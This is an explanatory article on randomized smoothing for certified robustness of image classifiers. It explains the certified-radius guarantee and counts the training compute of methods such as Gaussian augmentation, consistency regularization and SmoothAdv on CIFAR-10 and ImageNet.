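# The training cost of classifiers built for randomized smoothing

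## What is randomized smoothing, and why is the network trained on noise?

Randomized smoothing gives an image classifier a mathematical guarantee. For each input, the classifier returns a class and a distance, and no change to the image smaller than that distance can alter the class. The method works with a neural network of any architecture and size. In practice, however, the guarantees are very weak unless the network has learned to classify noisy images, so getting useful guarantees normally requires training the network on such images. Since 2019, researchers have proposed several ways to do this training, and the most demanding take several times as much computation as the simplest.

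Randomized smoothing is a defence against adversarial examples. When a network classifies an image correctly, an attacker can usually make it return a wrong class by changing the image too slightly for the eye to notice. Stronger attacks later broke many defences, so some researchers turned to certified defences, which come with a proof that covers every attack up to some size.

### The guarantee

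Randomized smoothing involves two classifiers. The base classifier, f, is an ordinary neural network. The smoothed classifier, g, returns the class that f most often gives when Gaussian noise is added to the input:

g(x) = the class c that maximizes P(f(x + ε) = c), where ε ~ N(0, σ²I)

The noise is independent for each pixel value, and its standard deviation σ is the noise level. Pixel values here run from 0 to 1, so σ = 0.5 is heavy noise.

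Suppose f assigns the noisy copies of an image to their most common class with probability p_A, and to the runner-up class with probability p_B. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that g returns the same class for every input within a distance

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

of the original. R is the certified radius, and the distance is the ordinary Euclidean one (ℓ2), taken over all pixel values at once. The function Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function: it converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so that Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) ≈ 2.33.

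Most papers use a shorter form. Since p_B can be no larger than 1 − p_A, and Φ⁻¹(1 − p) = −Φ⁻¹(p), the radius is at least

R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A)

*Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) explains that the shorter form certifies no radius once p_A drops to one half, whereas the longer form still can. Cohen and colleagues judged that little is lost by using the shorter form, because in their experiments the votes that didn't go to the top class tended to go to a single other class.

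If σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.99, then R = 0.5 × 2.326, or about 1.16. In the proof, this radius comes from the worst case: of all base classifiers that give the top class probability p_A at this image, the one most vulnerable to an attack in a given direction. That classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to the attack. If the attacker moves the image a distance d, it still gives the top class with probability Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ). In the example, that probability is 0.91 at d = 0.5, 0.63 at d = 1, and one half at d = 1.16, where the majority is lost. A real network with the same p_A does at least as well. Because the worst classifier is a possible one, nobody can prove a larger radius from these probabilities alone.

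Small increases in p_A enlarge the radius a lot when p_A is near 1. With σ still at 0.5, a p_A of 0.9 gives a radius of 0.64, and a p_A of 0.999 gives 1.55. A change of length 1.0 can take one pixel value from black to white, or shift a thousand pixel values by 8 steps out of 255 each.

### Certifying an image and scoring a classifier

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so certification relies on sampling. The usual procedure, which Cohen and colleagues named CERTIFY, first runs 100 noisy copies of the image through the base classifier to guess the top class. It then runs 100,000 fresh copies, counts how many fall in that class, and turns the count into a lower confidence bound on p_A. If the bound is above one half, the procedure substitutes it for p_A in σΦ⁻¹(p_A) to get the radius. Otherwise it abstains. For each image, the chance of reporting too large a radius is normally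 capped at 0.001.

Sampling reduces the radius only slightly in the worked example. If 99,000 of the 100,000 copies agree, the bound is about 0.989 and the radius shrinks from 1.16 to roughly 1.145. Sampling also caps the radius for any image at about 3.81σ, because even when all 100,000 copies agree, the bound is only 0.001^(1/100,000), or about 0.99993.

Two scores summarize the results over a test set. Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test images that the smoothed classifier gets right with a certified radius of at least r. At r = 0 it is the plain accuracy of the smoothed classifier, and plotted against r it gives a falling curve. The average certified radius, or ACR, is the mean radius over the test set, with misclassified images counting as zero:

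ACR = (1/N) Σ R(x) · 1[g(x) = y]

where N is the number of test images, y is the true label and the bracket equals 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The ACR is also the area under the certified-accuracy curve, an identity that appears in *MACER* (2020), the paper behind one of the later training methods. It is convenient to have one number, and most papers on training report it, though Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, object that gains on easy images dominate it.

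### The standard test cases

Nearly all the evidence on training cost comes from two pairings of a dataset with a network. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images (32 × 32 pixels) in ten classes, 50,000 of them for training, and its usual base classifier is ResNet-110. ImageNet has 1.2 million training images in 1,000 classes, which are fed to the network at 224 × 224 pixels, and its usual base classifier is ResNet-50. Both are residual networks, which are convolutional networks with shortcut connections that skip over layers, and the number in each name is its number of layers. Cohen and colleagues used these pairings in 2019. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, kept them so that only the training method would differ, and so did Jeong and Shin (2020), in *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed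 Classifiers*.

Training time is measured in epochs or GPU-hours. An epoch is one pass through the whole training set. Jeong and Shin trained for 150 epochs on CIFAR-10 in batches of 256 images, or 196 weight updates per epoch, and for 90 epochs on ImageNet in batches of 200, or about 6,000 updates per epoch. A GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for one hour. Cohen and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on four NVIDIA RTX 2080 Ti cards for about three days, which is a little under 300 GPU-hours.

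Certification takes substantial compute in addition to training. On a single card of that type, Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds to certify a CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds for an ImageNet image. At that rate, the full CIFAR-10 test set of 10,000 images takes about 42 GPU-hours, and the 500 ImageNet images that researchers usually certify take about 15. In *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability*, Kumari, Bhardwaj and Jindal (2023) count the sampling needed for certification among the main obstacles to using the method at scale. But for a given network architecture and number of samples, certification takes the same compute however the network was trained, so it doesn't affect a comparison between training methods.

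### Why a network trained on clean images fails

The guarantee holds for any base classifier, however it was trained. A network that labels every noisy image "frog", for example, has p_A = 1 everywhere and gets the largest possible radius on every input, but it is correct only on images of frogs. High certified accuracy requires a base classifier that consistently predicts the correct class under noise.

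An ordinary network has not been trained to classify noisy images. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, and adding noise with σ = 0.5 to each of them moves the image a distance of about 28, while certified radii are around 1. Cohen and colleagues point out that at moderately high σ, the distributions of natural images and their noisy versions hardly overlap, so there is no particular reason to expect a network trained on natural images to classify noisy ones correctly.

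Training on noise greatly increases certified accuracy. *Denoised Smoothing* (Salman, Sun and colleagues, 2020) compared smoothed networks that had ordinary training with smoothed networks trained on noise. For ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10, certified accuracy at radius 0.25 was 7% with ordinary training and 59% with noise. Even at radius zero, the smoothed network with ordinary training was right about 10% of the time, the same as guessing among ten classes. On ImageNet, ResNet-50 with ordinary training did better at radius 0.25, with 32% against 62% for training on noise, but fell to 4% against 52% at 0.5 and 0% against 39% at 1.0. These figures were computed with 10,000 noisy copies per image instead of 100,000, which makes the radii a little smaller but cannot account for gaps of that size.

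In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) report the same sharp drop for clean-trained networks on both datasets. They still list the dependence on noise training as one of randomized smoothing's two practical bottlenecks, along with certification. Their paper and *Denoised Smoothing* both propose ways to certify a network without training it on noise.

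### Gaussian augmentation

The simplest remedy is to train on the kind of images that the network will have to classify. This is Gaussian augmentation, which Cohen and colleagues took over from earlier work on smoothing. At each training step the program draws one fresh sample of Gaussian noise for each image in the batch, adds it, runs the noisy image through the network, and updates the weights against the original label. The loss, as Jeong and Shin write it, is

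L = E_δ[ℓ(F(x + δ), y)], where δ ~ N(0, σ²I)

Here F(x + δ) is the network's list of class probabilities for the noisy image, y is the true label and ℓ is the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true class. The formula averages over all possible noise, and training estimates that average from a single draw. The estimate is crude for any one image at any one step, but the noise is new each time, so over 150 epochs the network trains on 150 different noisy versions of every image. The training step is otherwise ordinary, except that the program must add the noise before it rescales the colour channels, so that σ and the certified radius stay in the original pixel units.

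The radius grows with p_A, which for a correctly classified image is the probability that f classifies a noisy copy correctly. Ideally, training would maximize the logarithm of that probability, summed over the training images, but a vote is either right or wrong and so provides no useful gradient. Cohen and colleagues replace the vote with the network's probability for the true class, which is a smooth approximation. They then move the logarithm inside the average over noise, which can only make the quantity smaller (Jensen's inequality). The result is the negative of the loss above, so lowering the loss raises a lower bound on an approximation of the ideal objective.

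That leaves some room for improvement, as Cohen and colleagues suspected. They suggested that training the base classifier to maximize certified accuracy at a chosen radius might work better.

### Choosing the noise level

The noise level is the main setting in the whole method, and it pulls in two directions. The radius is σ times Φ⁻¹(p_A), so more noise means a larger radius as long as p_A holds up. But more noise also hides more of the picture, and p_A falls. The results of Cohen and colleagues for ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10 show both effects. Each entry is certified accuracy in percent, with a column for each noise level and a row for each radius r:

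| Radius r | σ = 0.12 | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.50 | σ = 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83 | 77 | 66 | 47 |
| 0.25 | 60 | 61 | 55 | 41 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 42 | 43 | 34 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 25 | 32 | 28 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 22 | 22 |
| 1.25 | 0 | 0 | 14 | 17 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 14 |

The zeros appear because the certified radius cannot exceed 3.81σ, which is 0.46 for σ = 0.12 and 0.95 for σ = 0.25. No noise level is best at every radius. Training with little noise keeps most of the accuracy but only protects against small perturbations, while certifying a radius of 1.5 means accepting a classifier that is wrong on more than half of unaltered images.

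The average certified radius (ACR) over the test set does not settle the choice of σ either. Jeong and Shin give the ACR of Gaussian augmentation on CIFAR-10 as 0.424 at σ = 0.25, 0.525 at 0.50 and 0.542 at 1.00, so the last doubling of the noise barely raises it. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) reports that the ACR starts to fall somewhere between σ = 0.50 and 1.00. ImageNet classifiers can tolerate more noise because the images are larger. Averaging each 2 × 2 block of pixels halves the noise, so an image with twice the resolution can take twice the σ and get twice the radius. ImageNet results therefore commonly extend to radii of 3 and beyond.

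Each noise level normally needs its own network. Cohen and colleagues fixed the noise at σ = 0.50 for certification and varied it in training. Certified accuracy dropped whenever the two levels differed, and training with too little noise seemed to do more harm than training with too much. The four columns of the table are therefore four separate training runs, and a paper that covers the usual levels of 0.25, 0.50 and 1.00 has to run its training method three times on each dataset. Moving away from a single global noise level also takes extra compute. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) adds a trained estimator of the noise variance, and that component alone took 504 GPU-hours (63 hours on eight RTX 4090 cards) in the larger of two settings.

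## How is the cost of a training step counted?

Training times in GPU-hours are hard to compare between papers because they depend on the card, the code and the job's setup. A count of network passes depends on none of these and can be calculated from the settings that papers publish. The unit here is one forward pass, which turns one noisy copy of one image into class probabilities. Drawing the noise takes almost no computation by comparison, since a CIFAR-10 image needs 3,072 random numbers, while a forward pass through ResNet-110 takes hundreds of millions of multiplications.

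### Weight updates and attack steps

To improve the network, the program has to know how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. These rates of change are the gradients, and the program computes them in a backward pass, which works from the loss back to the first layer. Take a layer that multiplies its input a by a matrix of weights W. If d is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output, the backward pass computes two products:

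- d aᵀ, the gradient for the layer's weights
- Wᵀd, the gradient for the layer's input, which the layer before it needs in turn

In each layer, the backward pass computes two products, one for the gradient with respect to the weights W and one for the gradient with respect to the input a. Each takes about as much arithmetic as the forward product Wa. If a forward pass on one image is one unit, the backward pass therefore takes about two units, and a weight update takes about three in total.

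Marius Hobbhahn and Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, calculated the ratio of computation in the backward pass to computation in the forward pass, then measured it. The ratio can range from one to three depending on the network, but it is close to two for deep convolutional networks with large batches. The backward pass takes less computation in the first layer, because ordinary training doesn't need the gradient with respect to the pixels. Updating the weights adds a negligible amount of computation in a convolutional network. Their measuring tool miscounted some operations, so they could not completely rule out a mistake.

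Adversarial training needs the gradient with respect to the pixels. Before each weight update, the program searches for a small change to the image that raises the loss. The search takes T attack steps, each of which moves the image slightly along that gradient. An attack step consists of a forward pass and the Wᵀd products all the way down to the pixels. The weights stay fixed during the search, so the program can skip the d aᵀ products, and each attack step takes two units of computation.

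*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) uses the same count for adversarial training with ten attack steps. The attack takes 21 units: 20 for the ten steps and 1 for a forward pass on the clean image. The loss compares the network's outputs on the clean and attacked images, which adds 6 units. The total is 27 units, nine times that of an ordinary update, and PyTorch's operation counter gave the same figure.

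The saving depends on how the attack is coded. In SmoothAdv, the method of Salman and colleagues, the attack targets the smoothed classifier. Torchattacks, a PyTorch library of attacks, includes a version adapted from their released code. This version computes the gradient for the perturbation alone, so two units per step is probably the right count for SmoothAdv.

Other authors count more coarsely. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) counts each attack step as equal to a weight update, so adversarial training with T attack steps takes T + 1 times as much compute as ordinary training. *Fast is better than free* (2020) puts the factor at T. For ten attack steps, these rules give factors of 11 and 10, compared with 7.7 when each attack step counts as two units.

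### The cost multiple

Gaussian augmentation trains on one noisy copy of each image, so it uses three units of compute per image, the same as ordinary training on clean images. This makes it a convenient baseline. A method's cost multiple is its compute per epoch divided by that of Gaussian augmentation on the same network.

Two settings determine the multiple: the number of noise samples per image, m, and the number of attack steps, T. With m noisy copies of each image, every pass happens m times, so a method that only draws more noise has a cost multiple of m. With an attack, each image costs 2mT units for the search and 3m for the weight update:

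cost multiple = (3m + 2mT)/3 = m(1 + 2T/3)

If the code also computes weight gradients during the attack, the multiple rises to m(1 + T), which the table shows in brackets.

| Noise samples m | T = 0 | T = 1 | T = 2 | T = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.7 (2) | 2.3 (3) | 7.7 (11) |
| 2 | 2 | 3.3 (4) | 4.7 (6) | 15.3 (22) |
| 4 | 4 | 6.7 (8) | 9.3 (12) | 30.7 (44) |
| 8 | 8 | 13.3 (16) | 18.7 (24) | 61.3 (88) |
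| 16 | 16 | 26.7 (32) | 37.3 (48) | 122.7 (176) |

Methods without an attack are in the T = 0 column. Consistency regularization, which penalizes the network for making different predictions on noisy copies of the same image, needs at least two copies per image. Jeong and Shin note that these samples are the only computation it adds to training. MACER, which enlarges the certified radius directly, typically uses 16 copies.

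SmoothAdv's cost multiple depends on the number of noise samples and attack steps. On CIFAR-10, Salman and colleagues tried 1, 2, 4 and 8 noise samples with 2 to 10 attack steps, giving multiples from 2.3 to 61. On ImageNet, they used one noise sample with one or two steps, giving multiples of 1.7 and 2.3 respectively. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) attributes the entire extra cost of adversarial training to the search for the perturbation. That holds for SmoothAdv with one noise sample, but additional samples also multiply the cost of the weight update.

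### From one epoch to a whole run

The cost multiple covers a single epoch, but methods also differ in how many epochs they need. The whole-run multiple accounts for this by dividing the compute of a method's full schedule by that of a Gaussian augmentation run of standard length, here 150 epochs on CIFAR-10. For example, a method with a cost multiple of 4 that trains for 300 epochs on CIFAR-10 has a whole-run multiple of 8.

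The computation per epoch and the computation for the whole run can differ greatly in how much they increase over ordinary training. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (2019) proposes taking the pixel gradient from the same backward pass that updates the weights, which adds almost no computation. Each pass provides only one attack step, so the program trains on the same batch several times in a row and cuts the number of epochs by the same factor. With eight repeats, an epoch takes eight times as much computation, but the whole run takes about as much as ordinary training.

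Leaving out pretraining can make the count much too low. Salman and colleagues pretrained some networks on ImageNet images shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels, then adapted them to CIFAR-10 in only 30 epochs. With m = 8 and T = 10, those 30 epochs took as much compute as about 12 standard Gaussian runs. The pretraining took 150 epochs on 24 times as many images, with m = 1 and T = 2, which adds another 56 runs. Several adapted networks can share one pretrained network, so the amount of pretraining compute to count toward each depends on how many there are.

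Finding good settings also takes compute. Salman and colleagues' CIFAR-10 grid has four values of m, five of T, four noise levels, four attack sizes and two kinds of attack. Training every combination would produce 640 networks and, by the formula above, take as much compute as 12,000 Gaussian runs.

### What has to stay in memory

A method can need a lot of compute and little memory, or the reverse. During a forward pass the program stores the output of every layer, because the backward pass uses it as the a in the next layer's d aᵀ. In a deep network these stored values usually take up most of the memory. The form of the loss determines whether the program has to hold them for all m copies at once.

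Some losses add up a separate term for each copy, such as the cross-entropy of each prediction against the true label. With such a loss, the program can run the forward and backward passes on one copy, add its gradient to a running total, and free the memory before starting the next. The total gradient is the same as if the program had processed all the copies together.

Other losses depend on the average prediction, p̄ = (1/m) Σ F(x + δᵢ), where F(x + δᵢ) is the list of class probabilities for copy i. If the loss is h(p̄), its gradient with respect to the weights is

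(1/m) Σ Jᵢᵀ h′(p̄)

where Jᵢ describes how the prediction on copy i changes with the weights. The factor h′(p̄) appears in every term, and the program cannot compute it until it has run all m forward passes. It must therefore either keep the stored values for every copy or throw them away and run each forward pass again. Repeating the pass raises the price of an update from three units per copy to four. In consistency regularization, where the loss compares each prediction with the average, this would raise the cost multiple at m = 2 from 2 to about 2.7.

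SmoothAdv's attack also uses an average, but only of the probabilities for the true class. Its loss is −log((1/m) Σ pᵢ), where pᵢ is that probability on copy i, and the gradient is −(Σ ∇pᵢ)/(Σ pᵢ). A program could therefore sum the numerator and denominator separately, one copy at a time, then divide. The weight update that follows uses a separate loss for each copy, so it can also be computed in pieces.

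Programs usually save memory by processing fewer images at a time, since only noisy copies of the same image have to be processed together. Torchattacks does this when a batch has too many copies. Splitting the batch can slightly change the result in networks with batch normalization, such as ResNets, because during training they rescale their internal values using averages over the images they process together.

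In Jeong and Shin's measurements on CIFAR-10, memory use was only weakly related to compute. Peak memory was 2.9 GB for Gaussian augmentation and for consistency regularization, 3.0 GB for SmoothAdv and 9.4 GB for MACER, although SmoothAdv took the longest to train. Attack steps add little to the peak because the program can free the memory from one step before starting the next. Consistency regularization used two copies of each image but no more memory than training with one copy, which suggests that the code processed fewer images at once.

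Salman and colleagues also tried an attack that needs no backward pass. It estimates the gradient from the noise and the network's outputs alone, so each step takes one unit per copy and stores no layer outputs. The attack was quite weak, probably because the estimates were too noisy.

### Training compared with certification

Training and certification can be compared in the same unit. The general rule in Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* is to multiply the compute for a forward and backward pass by the number of examples and the number of epochs. For Gaussian augmentation on CIFAR-10, that is 150 epochs × 50,000 images × 3 units per forward and backward pass, or about 2.3 × 10⁷ units. Certification needs only forward passes, but 100,100 of them per image. The figures below are calculated from the published settings, with 150 epochs for every training method.

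| Task on CIFAR-10 | Forward-pass units |
|---|---|
| Gaussian augmentation | 2.3 × 10⁷ |
| Consistency regularization, m = 2 | 4.5 × 10⁷ |
| SmoothAdv, m = 2, T = 10 | 3.5 × 10⁸ |
| Certifying all 10,000 test images | 1.0 × 10⁹ |
| SmoothAdv, m = 8, T = 10 | 1.4 × 10⁹ |

Certifying all 10,000 test images takes about 44 times as much compute as training the network with Gaussian augmentation, so certifying 225 images takes as much as the whole training run. Switching from Gaussian augmentation to consistency regularization adds only about 2% to the combined compute for training and certifying the full test set, while the heaviest SmoothAdv setting more than doubles it.

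On ImageNet, by contrast, training takes more compute than certification even with Gaussian augmentation, the least compute-intensive method, because the training set is much larger and researchers usually certify only 500 images. Training with Gaussian augmentation takes 90 × 1.2 million × 3, or about 3.2 × 10⁸ units, and certification takes about 5 × 10⁷.

### Where pass counts and training times diverge

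A pass count measures arithmetic, but GPUs also spend time on other work or sit idle. If the GPU sits idle while the program reads each image from storage, decodes it, and crops or flips it, the delay is about the same for every method, so it adds the largest percentage to the training time of methods with few passes. Suppose that loading an image takes as long as three forward passes. Gaussian augmentation then takes the time of 6 forward passes per image instead of 3, and SmoothAdv with m = 2 and T = 10 takes 49 instead of 46. The ratio falls from 15.3 to about 8, so measured differences in training time can be much smaller than the ratios of pass counts suggest.

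GPUs also do the same arithmetic at different speeds. In Epoch AI's measurements, most networks used between 30% and 75% of the hardware's theoretical capacity, so two jobs with equal pass counts could differ in duration by a factor of 2.5. Duration also depends on how much of the work can run in parallel. Sixteen noise samples without an attack take about as much computation as two samples with ten attack steps (16 against 15.3), but the sixteen samples can go through the network at the same time, while the attack steps must run one after another.

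Elapsed time also depends on the number of GPUs. In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, the noise estimator took 25 times as long to train in the larger setting as in the smaller one, but used about 200 times as many GPU-hours because the larger job ran on eight GPUs instead of one.

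## Why is adversarial training of a smoothed classifier so expensive?

In the settings Salman and colleagues tried on CIFAR-10, SmoothAdv uses 7 to 184 units of compute per image at each training step, compared with 3 for Gaussian augmentation. Most of this compute goes into searching for a perturbation that misleads the smoothed classifier. The method has stayed in use despite the extra compute, and *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) still lists it among the standard ways to train a base classifier.

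### What the attack maximizes

A smoothed classifier is harder to attack than an ordinary network because it returns the winner of a vote, which gives the attack no useful gradient to follow.

Salman and colleagues therefore attack a soft version of the smoothed classifier, which averages the network's class probabilities instead of counting votes. For an image x with label y, the program looks for the image x′ within a distance ε of x that maximizes

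−log E_δ[F(x′ + δ)_y], where δ ~ N(0, σ²I)

F(x′ + δ)_y is the probability that the network assigns to the true class on a noisy copy. The distance ε is the attack radius, which the experimenter sets before training. It is separate from the certified radius, which the certification procedure computes afterwards. The attack can't prove the classifier robust, since a better search might find a worse perturbation, but the certificate doesn't depend on the attack.

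The formula takes the average first and the logarithm second. Cohen and colleagues had suggested the reverse order, E_δ[−log F(x′ + δ)_y], and found that attacks based on it were not effective. Suppose that the true class has probability 0.6 on one noisy copy and 0.01 on another, so the second vote is already lost. One perturbation lowers the 0.6 to 0.3, and another lowers the 0.01 to 0.001. This is how much each of them raises the two losses:

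| Change in probability | Average first (SmoothAdv) | Logarithm first |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 to 0.3 | 0.68 | 0.35 |
| 0.01 to 0.001 | 0.015 | 1.15 |

SmoothAdv's loss increases much more under the first perturbation, which may well flip a vote. The other loss increases more under the second, which makes a wrong vote more wrong and gains the attacker nothing. As Salman and colleagues put it, the logarithm-first version looks for an adversarial example of the base classifier that still works under noise, while theirs attacks the smoothed classifier directly. The outer logarithm doesn't change which x′ is worst.

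### One training step

For each image in the batch, the program does the following:

1. It draws m noise samples δ₁, …, δ_m and starts the search at x̂ = x.
2. It runs the m noisy copies x̂ + δᵢ through the network, averages the probabilities of the true class, and computes the gradient of minus the logarithm of that average with respect to x̂.
3. It moves x̂ along the gradient and, if x̂ is now more than ε away from x, pulls it back to distance ε. It carries out steps 2 and 3 a total of T times.
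4. It updates the weights on the m images x̂ + δᵢ, each with the original label.

This version uses projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack. It takes T steps of length 2ε/T, where ε is the maximum allowed distance from the original image. The steps total 2ε, so even a one-step attack can reach the edge of the allowed region. The paper's other attack, DDN (decoupled direction and norm), looks for the nearest misclassified image instead of the worst one within a fixed distance. For both attacks, ε is zero during the first epoch and grows to its full value over the first ten epochs.

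The program uses the same m noise samples in every attack step and again in the weight update. Salman and colleagues suggest that this stabilizes the attack. Reusing the samples saves almost no compute, because x̂ changes at each step and the network has to process all m noisy copies again.

With ten attack steps, the search takes 20 of every 23 units of compute, or 87%, whatever the value of m. With a single step it takes 40%.

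A handful of samples gives only a rough estimate of the average over all possible noise. When Salman and colleagues used the attack to test finished classifiers, it kept getting stronger as they added samples, up to about 128. In training, they used no more than eight. Training with 128 samples and ten steps would take about 980 times as much computation as Gaussian augmentation.

### Attacking the base classifier instead

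Salman and colleagues found that SmoothAdv had noticeably better certified accuracy at all radii than a simpler approach, which attacks the base classifier and leaves noise out of the search. They tested two versions of the simpler approach. Both attacked the clean image, but one trained directly on the result and the other added noise first. The comparison ran SmoothAdv at m = 1 and T = 2, used four noise levels and four attack radii, and took the best certified accuracy at each radius.

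All three methods use the same compute at these settings, seven units per image. With a single noise sample, there is nothing to average, so the position of the logarithm makes no difference. SmoothAdv's advantage over the version with added noise must therefore come from searching for the perturbation on a noisy copy of the image and then training on that same copy. The smoothed classifier uses the base classifier only on noisy images, so a perturbation that makes the base classifier misclassify a clean image may be of little use for training.

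However, a single-sample attack is a poor test of a trained classifier. In the same paper, SmoothAdv with one sample was less effective against smoothed classifiers than an ordinary attack computed on the base classifier, and it became more effective only with more samples.

### A cheaper gradient that failed

Salman and colleagues derived their cheaper attack, the one without a backward pass, from an identity known as Stein's lemma:

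∇E_δ[F(x′ + δ)_y] = E_δ[(δ/σ²) F(x′ + δ)_y]

The right-hand side contains no gradient. The program adds up the noise samples, each weighted by the probability that the network gave the true class on the corresponding noisy copy. On average, the sum points in the direction that makes the true class more likely, so the attack moves in the opposite direction. The estimate is unbiased, unlike SmoothAdv's, and would work even on hard votes.

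A rough calculation supports their suspicion that the attack was weak because its estimates were too noisy. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5, the vector δ/σ² has a length of about 111. If the true class has a probability of around one half, each sample contributes a vector of length about 55. The gradient being estimated has a length of at most 0.4/σ, or 0.8, by a smoothness property proved in the same paper. The random error shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so reducing it to the size of the largest possible gradient would take about 4,800 samples. SmoothAdv can work with few samples because a backward pass gives the exact gradient for each noisy copy.

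### Settings on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

On CIFAR-10, Salman and colleagues trained each network on one NVIDIA P100 GPU. They report only a range for the training time, from a few hours to a few days depending on m and T. This roughly fits the pass counts. The heaviest setting (m = 8, T = 10) takes 26 times as much compute as the lightest (m = 1, T = 2), so if the lightest took three hours, the heaviest would take a little over three days.

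The ImageNet runs used one noise sample and an attack of either one PGD step or two DDN steps. Covering every combination of three noise levels, four attack radii and the two attacks required 24 networks, which together took about as much compute as 48 Gaussian runs on ImageNet. The heaviest CIFAR-10 setting would have been impractical there, because a Gaussian run takes nearly 300 GPU-hours and a single network trained with that setting would have taken about two years on one GPU.

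The light settings were enough to help. At σ = 0.50, one PGD step with ε = 1.0 raised certified accuracy at radius 1.0 from 37% to 43%. When Jeong and Shin later selected the best of the released networks, they chose ones trained with a single PGD step at both noise levels they studied.

### Do more samples and steps pay?

Salman and colleagues concluded that networks trained with more noise samples (m) tend to have higher certified accuracy. They compared the best network at each radius, chosen from all their noise levels, attack radii and step counts, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of m, but their detailed results make it possible to do so. The table below covers PGD training on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.50. The columns for each radius r give certified accuracy in percent, and the last column gives the area under the certified-accuracy curve up to r = 1.75, calculated from results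 at intervals of 0.25. The ACR is slightly larger because it covers the whole curve. The row with ε = 2.0, T = 10 and m = 2 uses Jeong and Shin's measurements of the released network.

| ε | T | m | Cost multiple | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.5 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2 | 1 | 2.3 | 57 | 46 | 33 | 23 | 0.65 |
| 1.0 | 2 | 2 | 4.7 | 60 | 48 | 35 | 24 | 0.68 |
| 1.0 | 2 | 8 | 18.7 | 62 | 50 | 35 | 20 | 0.68 |
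| 1.0 | 10 | 1 | 7.7 | 55 | 45 | 33 | 24 | 0.64 |
| 1.0 | 10 | 2 | 15.3 | 61 | 48 | 35 | 22 | 0.67 |
| 1.0 | 10 | 8 | 61.3 | 64 | 49 | 34 | 22 | 0.67 |
| 2.0 | 2 | 1 | 2.3 | 47 | 41 | 35 | 26 | 0.63 |
| 2.0 | 2 | 4 | 9.3 | 53 | 46 | 36 | 27 | 0.67 |
| 2.0 | 2 | 8 | 18.7 | 57 | 46 | 38 | 28 | 0.69 |
| 2.0 | 10 | 2 | 15.3 | 53 | 45 | 37 | 29 | 0.68 |
| 2.0 | 10 | 8 | 61.3 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 0.16 |

At ε = 1.0, a second noise sample raises the area by about 0.03, and going from two samples to eight adds nothing. Ten attack steps do no better than two. The network trained with two samples and two steps is about as good as the one trained with eight samples and ten steps, which took 13 times as much compute.

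At ε = 2.0 with two steps, going from one sample to eight raises the area from 0.63 to 0.69, with most of the gain at small radii. A likely reason is that with one sample the program can fit the perturbation to a particular draw of noise, which makes the training image very hard and lowers accuracy. With eight samples, the perturbation has to work against eight draws at once, so it does less harm on each. Using more samples then has partly the same effect as using a smaller attack radius. At ε = 1.0 and T = 10, going from one sample to eight raises accuracy at radius 0 from 55% to 64% but lowers it at radius 1.75 from 18% to 14%.

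Each row comes from a single training run, so differences of 0.01 in the area mean little. Jeong and Shin repeated SmoothAdv training five times on MNIST, a simpler dataset of handwritten digits, and found a standard deviation in the ACR below 0.002. Nobody has published repeated runs for the CIFAR-10 grid.

The last row is a failed run. Its certified accuracy is about 10% at every radius, the same as that of a classifier that gives every image the same class. At least three of the PGD runs ended this way, all with four or eight samples, and together they used as much compute as about 110 Gaussian runs.

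In Jeong and Shin's experiments with σ = 0.50 and ten PGD steps, reducing the number of samples m from 8 to 2 and raising the attack radius ε from 1.0 to 2.0 increased the ACR from 0.689 to 0.717, at a quarter of the compute. The improvement probably comes from the larger attack radius, because two samples and eight give the same ACR in the table at ε = 1.0. The same change of settings at σ = 1.00 raised the ACR from 0.682 to 0.785.

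Increasing the attack radius ε adds no computation, since the program takes the same number of steps. It lowers accuracy at small radii and raises it at large ones. With two attack steps and one sample, increasing ε from 1.0 to 2.0 lowers accuracy at radius 0 from 57% to 47% and raises it at radius 1.75 from 18% to 23%.

### The cost of finding the settings

Since the best attack radius and number of samples differ between noise levels, someone has to find them by training many networks. For one noise level and one attack radius, the PGD grid has 20 combinations of m and T. Their cost multiples add up to the sum of the m values times the sum of the factors 1 + 2T/3:

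(1 + 2 + 4 + 8) × (2.33 + 3.67 + 5 + 6.33 + 7.67) = 15 × 25 = 375 Gaussian runs

Adversarial training at all 16 pairs of noise level and attack radius takes as much compute as 6,000 Gaussian training runs, or about two years on one GPU even if each Gaussian run takes only three hours.

This is an upper estimate, because it assumes that Salman and colleagues trained a network for every combination. Their published PGD results cover only 11 of the 20 combinations of m and T. They include all five step counts with one noise sample, but only two steps and ten steps with more samples. Training those 11 networks takes as much compute as 165 Gaussian runs, or about 2,600 runs across all 16 grids. The DDN attack roughly doubles this. Jeong and Shin describe the search as covering hundreds of models, which fits the published results.

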